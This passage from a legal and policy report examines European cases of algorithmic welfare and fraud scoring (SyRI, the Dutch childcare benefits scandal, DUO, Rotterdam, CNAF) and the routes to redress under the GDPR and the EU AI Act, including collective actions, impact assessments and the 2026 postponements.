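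The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but the authority could still try an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS deleted the system in 2020 because of the ban, losing most of an investment of about €2.5 million, and will not rebuild it despite winning the case. AMS head Johannes Kopf said that one would probably use AI today instead of regression.

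Austria may yet get the kind of law that the authority found missing. A draft law would expressly allow and regulate automated systems in public administration. The digital rights group epicenter.works commented on the draft in April 2026 and welcomed such a framework in principle (Kneidinger and Lohninger, 2026, *KI in der Verwaltung, Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz, Verwaltungsstrafgesetz, Änderung (89/ME)*).

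### SyRI

The Dutch system SyRI, short for "system risk indication", searched government records for signs of benefit and tax fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how it worked. Public bodies, such as municipalities and the tax authority, first agreed on a list of risk indicators. A government-linked foundation then combined their data, replaced names with codes and compared each record with the indicators. It restored the names in suspicious cases and passed those cases to the social affairs ministry, which examined them before sending out risk reports.

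The law allowed the use of 17 broad categories of data. The government gave a few examples of indicators: two people who seem to live together but report different addresses, a bank balance that rises sharply within a year, and ownership of several garages and vehicles. It kept the model secret from the public, parliament and the judges.

SyRI is weaker evidence about group-level inference than its fame suggests. Conflicting addresses are an inconsistency in people's own records, which can be found without statistics about other people. The example of people with several garages is closer to a group-level inference, since most of them presumably hide nothing. The court saw no sign that SyRI used data mining or "deep learning", though the law did not rule out either.

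Six organisations, including a lawyers' human rights group and a trade union confederation, sued the state. Two well-known writers joined them, but the district court in The Hague declared the writers' claims inadmissible for procedural reasons. In February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to do so, but they found no fair balance between that aim and the intrusion. The law did not specify which facts indicated a higher risk, and nobody had to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or reported them. SyRI had run only in poor districts, and the court saw a risk that it would link fraud to low income or an immigrant background. The judges used the GDPR's principles of transparency,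 purpose limitation and data minimisation to interpret Article 8.

The organisations had also argued that each risk report was an automated decision under Article 22. The court agreed that a report affected people significantly, although it had no legal effect. It left open whether the other conditions of Article 22 were met, because it could apply Article 8 without deciding this.

Because the court relied on human rights law, it could rule against the whole system without deciding how much a civil servant had contributed to each report. But nobody who had been reported learned why. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider the ruling's immediate effects limited, since the judges ruled on this legislation and said little about automated fraud detection in general. A government that described its model more openly and limited the data more strictly might satisfy the same test.

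### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud. It often demanded the whole benefit back because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, which left families with debts of tens of thousands of euros. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

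A risk model was only one of the causes. It scored benefit applications, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International criticised the fact that these officials were not told why an application had scored highly. Without that information, they could not judge whether there had been good reason to suspect the family they were investigating.

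Officials also suspected whole groups of parents without using a model. In 2014 they stopped payments to more than 200 families because they suspected the families' childminding agency. The demands for full repayment came from a strict reading of benefits law that the country's highest administrative court supported until October 2019. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have flagged some honest parents, who would then have faced the same strict rules.

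The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration twice. The first fine was €2.75 million, imposed in December 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. In 2018 the administration still held the dual nationality of about 1.4 million people, although it no longer needed this information. It also used nationality in the risk model and in searches for organised fraud.

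The second fine, of €3.7 million in April 2022, was for a blacklist of about 270,000 people whom officials had linked to possible fraud. The authority found that the list had no legal basis, contained wrong and outdated entries and was poorly secured. Some people on it were denied a payment plan for their debts, or faced extra checks, without knowing why.

Fines of this kind move money from one part of the state to another. Together, the two fines would cover the minimum compensation of €30,000 for only 215 families. Parents got that compensation because of journalists, members of parliament and a parliamentary inquiry. Some parents had asked the tax administration for their own files and received pages that were largely blacked out.

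### Student grants

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gave students more money if they lived away from their parents. Between 2012 and 2023 it used a risk profile to choose which students to check for falsely claiming to have moved out. The profile's three main inputs gave higher scores to younger students, students in vocational education and those who lived close to their parents. The profile was a points system based on staff experience, not a machine-learning model.

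The profile disproportionately selected students with a migration background, even though ethnicity was not an input, because these students more often attend vocational colleges and live near their parents. Journalists discovered the pattern in 2023 by asking lawyers about their clients in these cases, almost all of whom had a migration background. Students who hire a lawyer are not a random sample of those DUO checked, but later studies using national population statistics confirmed the imbalance.

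A student could dispute the result of a home visit by showing where she lived, but she could not have discovered the discrimination from her own file.

The education minister apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination. In November the data protection authority found that DUO had checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022 partly on the basis of the profile, and that the distinctions it drew had no objective justification. Because the selection was discriminatory, the processing also broke the GDPR, so the authority was using data protection law to enforce a standard from equality law.

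In an unusually broad remedy, the government set aside €61 million to refund fines and reclaimed grants to more than 10,000 current and former students, an average of about €6,000 each. Students did not have to prove that they had been honest. Those who had cheated were included because the state could no longer separate them fairly from the others, having found them all through the same discriminatory selection.

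### Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, fluency in Dutch and the length of a person's last relationship. Some inputs were caseworkers' impressions, such as how well someone could persuade others.

The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports obtained the model's code through freedom-of-information requests, and Rotterdam accidentally disclosed the training data. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* published their analysis in 2023. They changed one trait of an imaginary person at a time and found that being a woman, being a parent and speaking poor Dutch each raised the risk score. The city's welfare recipients could not have run this test, because they had no access to the model.

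The developers had trained the model on data about 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. If investigators had concentrated on certain groups, the model would have learned much more about misconduct in those groups than in others. Lenders have a similar problem with rejected applicants.

No court ruled on the model. The city's audit office warned in 2021 that inputs such as language could bias its results, and the city stopped using the model later that year. The people it had selected received no general compensation comparable to the students'.

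### The French family benefits agency

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, has scored recipients since about 2010 to choose whose files to check for errors and fraud. Each month it processes data on more than 32 million people, including over 13 million children, because it scores whole households. This is close to half the population and far more people than any of the Dutch systems covered.

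The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the source code of two older versions of the scoring algorithm and published it in 2023. Households scored higher if they had a low income, included someone unemployed, lived in a poor district or spent a large share of their income on rent. Receiving the disability allowance while working also raised the score.

The agency can defend such a model as a good way to find incorrect payments. Benefits for people on low or irregular incomes depend on many conditions and frequent declarations, so mistakes are more common. But then the state inspects the poorest households most often because its own rules are complex. An inspection burdens even a family that has done nothing wrong, since the agency can examine its bank accounts and may suspend payments.

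In October 2024 fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. They argued that it breaches the GDPR because the surveillance is disproportionate, and that it discriminates against groups such as single parents and disabled people. The case was still pending in mid-2025. Because the inputs and weights of at least the older models are known, the court can consider whether a scoring system is proportionate even if the public understands how it works. The SyRI judges did not have to answer that question.

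### Which law made the difference

| System | What stopped or changed it | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| Austrian employment service | A GDPR ban, which a court later annulled | The data protection authority |
| SyRI | Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights | Six organisations |
| Childcare benefits | Political pressure and a compensation scheme; GDPR fines came later | Parents, journalists, parliament and the data protection authority |
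| Student grants | Findings of indirect discrimination, and repayment | Journalists, the government and the data protection authority |
| Rotterdam | An audit, with no court ruling | The city's audit office |
| French family benefits | Pending in mid-2025, under the GDPR and equality law | Fifteen organisations |

For the five systems that were stopped or changed, the GDPR's general duties were more useful than its individual rights, which decided none of the outcomes. Regulators enforced the duties directly in three cases, and the judges in The Hague used them to interpret human rights law.

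In credit scoring, by contrast, individual applicants won both the SCHUFA case and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Someone who is refused a loan or a phone contract knows about the refusal and has a company to ask, while someone with a high fraud score may notice only that an inspector has come to the door. The inspection also puts a human between the score and any loss of benefits, which makes Article 22 harder to use. Article 23 lets national legislators restrict people's rights, including access to their data, where this is necessary and proportionate to protect inspections or public finances.

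In these six cases, people learned about biased selection mainly from the weights, the code or comparisons across thousands of files, none of which an ordinary access request would have produced. The cases are not a representative sample, however, so they cannot show that individual rights rarely help. They became famous because many people were affected or because outsiders obtained documents, while a claimant who has one wrong entry corrected attracts no attention.

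## Who can act for an affected group

The Dutch government repaid more than 10,000 students without asking each of them to prove a loss. A company that has scored people unlawfully has little reason to do the same unless someone forces it to. If the harm to each person is small, suing may not be worthwhile for any of them.

### A claim for €1,000

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who suffers "material or non-material damage" from a breach of the regulation can claim compensation. Non-material damage includes distress, and the leading case on such damage concerns a group-level inference.

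From 2017, Austria's postal company, Österreichische Post, collected information on residents' political leanings. According to the Court of Justice in *Österreichische Post* (2023), an algorithm used social and demographic criteria to define "target group addresses", which the company sold to organisations for targeted advertising. The company used statistical extrapolation to attribute to one lawyer a high affinity with a particular party.

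He had not consented, and he took offence. The company had not shared this estimate with anyone, but he said that he had suffered great upset, a loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure because it kept the data. He sued in Vienna for €1,000 and an order to stop the processing.

He won the order in July 2020, and the company's appeals failed. According to the law firm CMS, Austria's Supreme Court held that the company had needed his explicit consent to process data on his political opinions. But the lower courts refused him the money, because Austrian law compensated hurt feelings only above a "threshold of seriousness". The Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR allows such a threshold.

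On 4 May 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness to be compensated under the GDPR. The GDPR mentions no minimum, and judges would set one at different levels. The Court also held that a claimant must prove a breach, actual damage and a causal link between them. National law determines the amount, which must cover the whole damage but need not include punitive damages.

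The man still had to convince the Austrian judges that his feelings amounted to damage. Awards for this kind of harm can be low. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for a Facebook user who had lost control of data that strangers had copied from the platform.

Compensation for distress also depends on people finding out how they have been profiled. Someone who never learns that a company has labelled her a likely defaulter cannot be upset by it, so a company that keeps its profiling secret faces fewer such claims than one that discloses it.

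Causation was simple in the Austrian case, since the claimant would not have been offended without the unlawful estimate. It is harder to prove after a refused loan. Suppose the lender breaches Article 22 by refusing all 1,000 applicants without human review, and a proper review would have led to 300 loans. The breach then deprived 300 people of a loan, while the other 700 would have been refused anyway. Unless an applicant has evidence that sets her apart, such as payslips, she is probably one of the 700.

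### Why small losses stay out of court

Suppose an applicant can prove that she is one of the 300. She borrowed €5,000 for a year from another lender at four percentage points more, which cost her about €200. In a country where the loser pays both sides' legal costs, *K*, suing for damage *D* with a probability *p* of winning pays, on average, when

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *K*, that is, when *p* > *K* / (*K* + *D*).

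The table assumes costs of €2,000 for a single claim and €30,000 for a joint one.

| Claim | Amount | Chance of winning that makes it worth suing |
|---|---|---|
| One applicant's extra interest | €200 | Over 91% |
| The claim against Österreichische Post | €1,000 | Over 67% |
| The damages that the Bayreuth court awarded a refused borrower | €3,000 | Over 40% |
| The extra interest of all 300 applicants | €60,000 | Over 33% |

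The costs are invented, and real costs vary widely between countries. The formula also leaves out the claimant's own time. The Austrian claimant could represent himself before the Court of Justice, which few refused borrowers could do. Still, the Bayreuth case shows that a refused borrower can have a claim worth bringing alone, but claims for a few hundred euros seldom justify a separate lawsuit.

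The Court expects compensation to discourage companies from repeating a breach, but a few small claims will not do that. Spending 15 minutes reviewing each of the 1,000 applications would take the lender 250 hours of staff time and cost €10,000 at €40 an hour. If three applicants sued separately and won, the lender would pay €600 in compensation and €6,000 in costs, so it would be cheaper to skip the reviews. If all 300 won together, it would pay €90,000.

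Companies can object that combining claims makes them liable for ruinous sums over trivial harm. If a million Austrians each received €1,000 for an estimate of their party affinity that no advertiser saw, the postal company would owe €1 billion. Claimants must prove actual damage, which guards against this because most of those people probably never knew of the estimate or did not mind it. But this requirement also makes a joint claim for distress harder to bring, because people react differently to the same estimate.

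### Organisations that can sue or complain

Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit body to complain to a regulator or go to court on their behalf. The body can also claim compensation for them if national law allows it. The Uber fine began with a complaint that an organisation filed on behalf of 171 drivers, but fines go to the state, not the people affected.

Member states may also let such bodies act without a mandate. In 2022 the Court of Justice allowed a German federation of consumer organisations to sue Facebook's owner without one over what it told users about the data that games collected. The federation could describe a category of identifiable people instead of naming an affected user, and it did not have to prove that anyone had been harmed. An organisation could therefore try to stop the lender's automated refusals on behalf of "everyone whom the software refused",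 without identifying any of the 1,000.

Consumers have another route under the *Representative Actions Directive* of 2020, which covers breaches of the GDPR. Organisations that a member state has approved can ask a court to stop a practice or to order redress, such as compensation. They can seek an order to stop a practice without consumers signing up. For redress, each country chooses between opt-in, where only people who join are covered, and opt-out, where everyone affected is covered unless they leave. People who live outside the country where the case is brought must always opt in.

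The choice between opt-in and opt-out matters because most people do nothing. If 3% of the 300 applicants respond to a letter, an opt-in claim covers the nine who join, for €1,800, while an opt-out claim covers the 291 who don't withdraw, for €58,200.

The Netherlands has had an opt-out scheme for damages since January 2020. A non-profit foundation or association can claim for everyone in a defined group who lives in the country, if it represents them adequately. The scheme covers workers and benefit recipients as well as consumers.

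A Dutch foundation, The Privacy Collective, has used it against the software companies Oracle and Salesforce over online tracking for advertising. The foundation defined the group as all Dutch internet users whose data the companies had processed. In 2024, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal accepted "likes" on a web page and the backing of civil society organisations as proof that the foundation had real support, according to a post on the blog Transformative Private Law. The court was deciding whether the foundation could sue and did not rule on whether the companies had broken the law.

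The fifteen organisations that challenged the French family benefits agency want the scoring to end. Their case was still pending in mid-2025. Neither case has yet shown that a court can compensate people for having been put in a group by an algorithm.

### Whether inferred groups fall between the routes

A post on Transformative Private Law, summarising a paper from a December 2025 conference in Amsterdam, argues that current law leaves people affected by group-level inferences without effective redress. The GDPR compensates identifiable individuals, and the Representative Actions Directive protects only consumers. The AI Act often refers to harm to "groups of persons" but does not let those groups bring a collective action. Trade unions and ethnic minorities can organise, but the members of an algorithmic group are hard to identify, and a model may later regroup them.

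This argument is weak in the lender's case. Its applicants are consumers, and its files contain the name and score of everyone it refused, so a court could order it to write to all of them. The refusals have already happened, so it doesn't matter if the model later sorts people differently.

The argument is stronger for advertising, where a company may target a browser without keeping a list of names, and for people not acting as consumers. Workers, students and benefit recipients cannot use the directive. They can still get a system stopped by other means, as the SyRI case showed, but they may have to claim compensation individually unless their country has a scheme like the Dutch one.

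It is also doubtful whether an opt-out claim can include compensation under the GDPR. According to the post, such claims are unlawful without each person's mandate. The GDPR's wording supports this view, since the rule on acting without a mandate leaves out compensation and a recital expressly excludes it. The later *Representative Actions Directive* supports the opposite view, because it covers the GDPR and lets countries choose opt-out redress, which would achieve little in GDPR cases if everyone still had to sign a mandate. The 2022 ruling on Facebook did not settle the point, because the German federation was not seeking damages. If the post is right, the Dutch scheme would lose most of its advantage in profiling cases.

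If a claim succeeds, the court still has to divide the money. One suggestion in the post is to sort claimants into categories by type and degree of harm. For the lender's applicants, these might be people who paid more to borrow elsewhere, people who got no loan and people whose only harm was distress.

Categories don't solve the problem of causation, though. If nobody can tell which 300 of the 1,000 applicants would have passed a proper review, the court could pay each applicant 30% of the typical loss, or €60. The lender would pay the right total of €60,000, but 300 people would get too little and 700 would be paid for a loss they did not suffer. The court would be judging applicants by a group average, as the lender did, but in their favour. That is hard to reconcile with *Österreichische Post*, which ties compensation to the damage "actually suffered".

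### Assessing a system before it refuses anyone

Even if nobody brings a claim, Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Such processing includes systematic and extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The decisions need not be solely automated, so the lender needs an assessment even if a loan officer reviews every score.

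The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, examine whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to data subjects and set out measures against those risks. Where appropriate, the controller must ask data subjects or their representatives for their views. If a high risk would remain despite the measures, the controller must consult the regulator before starting the processing.

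Article 35 does not mention groups. It requires an assessment when there is a high risk to "natural persons", which could include people whose data the controller does not hold. But the assessment only has to cover risks to "data subjects". A developer that trains a model on volunteers' records could therefore argue that it need not consider the people whom others will later score with the model.

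Groups are relevant mainly because of the risk of discrimination, which a recital of the GDPR lists along with financial loss and "any other significant economic or social disadvantage". The lender cannot seriously assess that risk without comparing how often it refuses different groups. The better reading is therefore that the lender must consider groups whose members equality law protects. A duty to examine the effect on people with prepaid phones as a group is harder to find, although the lender should still count a wrongly refused loan as a risk to each of them.

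The main weakness of these assessments is that the controller judges its own system. The controller does not have to publish the result, and a regulator may never see it without asking. A lender that considers its 12% default rate well founded may conclude that the remaining risk is low, and the 1,000 applicants will not know that anyone assessed the risk. An assessment is more useful to an applicant later, if a regulator investigates and finds that the lender foresaw the harm or never looked for it.

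### What the AI Act bans

The AI Act bans two uses of profiling. Both have been banned since 2 February 2025 (Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a page on the act's amended dates). A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Act's ban on social scoring covers AI systems that rate people or groups over time by their social behaviour or by "known, inferred or predicted" personal characteristics, which expressly includes group-level inferences. But as the law firm Mishcon de Reya explains, quoting the act, the ban applies only if the score leads to bad treatment that either occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour.

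Ordinary credit scoring should pass this test. *Recital 31*, reproduced by Holistic AI, exempts lawful evaluations of people for a specific purpose, and repayment records come from the same context as a loan. The lender's three traits are more open to challenge. A regulator could ask what applying after midnight has to do with credit, and whether refusing someone for it is proportionate. The lender would answer that it scores each applicant only once, from her application, and that the trait predicts default. It would have more trouble defending a score that used social media posts. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF, notes that regulators' guidance on meaningful human intervention may help determine whether a score falls under this ban or under Article 22 of the GDPR.

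The second ban covers AI systems that predict, solely from profiling or an assessment of personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. The act allows AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. The ban is the closest EU law comes to forbidding group-level inference itself, since the police may not treat someone as a likely criminal only because similar people offended.

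FPF stresses that the ban is narrow. One verifiable fact about the suspect's own conduct may be enough for a prediction to no longer meet the ban's "solely" condition. The ban also covers only predictions of criminal offences, so it doesn't apply to a lender's prediction of default. It might apply to a model like Rotterdam's if the model predicted criminal benefit fraud, but probably not if it was only used to find incorrect payments.

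### Scores that are always high-risk

The AI Act imposes duties for most scoring instead of banning it. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, access to public benefits and credit scoring, but not financial fraud detection.

A supplier can normally exempt a listed system from the AI Act's high-risk category by showing that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares a file for a human. Article 6(3) of the Act removes this option for any listed system that profiles people. If a loan officer makes the real decision, the lender can fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but this does not affect whether its model is high-risk.

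The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. Some users must also assess its impact on fundamental rights before they deploy it. According to the wording that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, this duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not apply to an ordinary private employer that uses AI to screen candidates.

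Article 27 of the AI Act requires the user to identify in this assessment the "categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected" and the specific risks of harm to them. That goes further than Article 35 of the GDPR, but the act doesn't specify how finely to divide people. The lender could list only "loan applicants", or it could examine recent immigrants, night-shift workers and people with prepaid phones separately. It may refer to its data protection impact assessment for anything already covered there, and the EU's AI Office will supply a questionnaire. If the questionnaire doesn't require refusal rates by group, few companies are likely to volunteer them.

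### What applies now and what the EU postponed

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the adopted part of the Digital Omnibus, delayed most of these duties by sixteen months. The European Union said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

| Rule | Applies from | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on social scoring and on predicting crime solely by profiling | 2 February 2025 | In force |
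| Collective actions by consumer organisations over breaches of the AI Act (Article 110) | 27 July 2026 | In force |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 | In force on paper, with doubtful effect |
| Duties for listed high-risk systems, the profiling rule in Article 6(3) and the fundamental rights impact assessment | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Postponed from 2 August 2027 |
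| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest | Not yet in force |

FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same dates for high-risk systems. The row on public authorities matters for systems like those Austria, the Netherlands and France used, because a benefits agency could run an existing model until August 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

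Private companies may have even longer to comply. The act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 "only if" their design changes significantly afterwards. Once a supplier has lawfully sold one copy, it can keep selling the same model. The lender could therefore rent a scoring model in 2029 and never come under the high-risk rules, if the supplier first sold that model before that date and has not significantly changed it since. It is unclear whether retraining a model on newer loans counts as a significant change. If it does, lenders have a reason to keep using old models as their calibration gets worse, which would harm the applicants the act is meant to protect.

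The GDPR applies throughout this period, including its rules on automated decisions and impact assessments.

### An explanation when a human decides

Article 86 could help people whom the GDPR's right to an explanation does not reach. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it covers significant decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system. A person who considers that such a decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be solely automated, so a loan applicant could use this right if a loan officer refused her after reading her score. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so an applicant would still rely on the GDPR if software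 alone refused her.

Article 86 may not be usable yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the postponement is limited to Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that basis it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems is another obstacle, because it excludes their users from the whole act, not only Chapter III. A lender could therefore make a respectable legal argument for refusing a request today, and possibly for as long as it keeps the same model.

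Consumer organisations see the right to an explanation as a first step towards enforcement. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from their European federation, proposes that people ask for an explanation and then, if it suggests a breach, complain to the authority that supervises AI systems. BEUC wants official guidelines to require companies to explain decisions without being asked, and to give reasons within a short deadline if they refuse to explain. Unprompted explanations would help an applicant who knows that she was turned down but not that a model was involved, although she would still learn only about her own case.

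Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the supervising authority. They need no mandate from the people affected and need not have suffered harm themselves. The authority must take the complaint into account but does not have to give the complainant a remedy. The European Parliament had proposed a right for groups to complain, but the final text omits it.

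Consumer organisations can also go to court. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to the laws they can enforce collectively. For now, they can use the Act against a banned social score, but hardly against a badly tested credit model, because the testing duties do not yet apply.

National public bodies that enforce equality law may be better placed than either. Under the amended Article 77, they can obtain the documents that the act requires companies to keep through the authority that supervises AI systems. That authority must request the documents from the supplier or user where necessary. Before any applicant complains, an equality body could use them to examine how a supplier tested a credit model on different groups. But suppliers of high-risk systems do not have to produce the most useful documents, such as records of bias tests, until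 December 2027.
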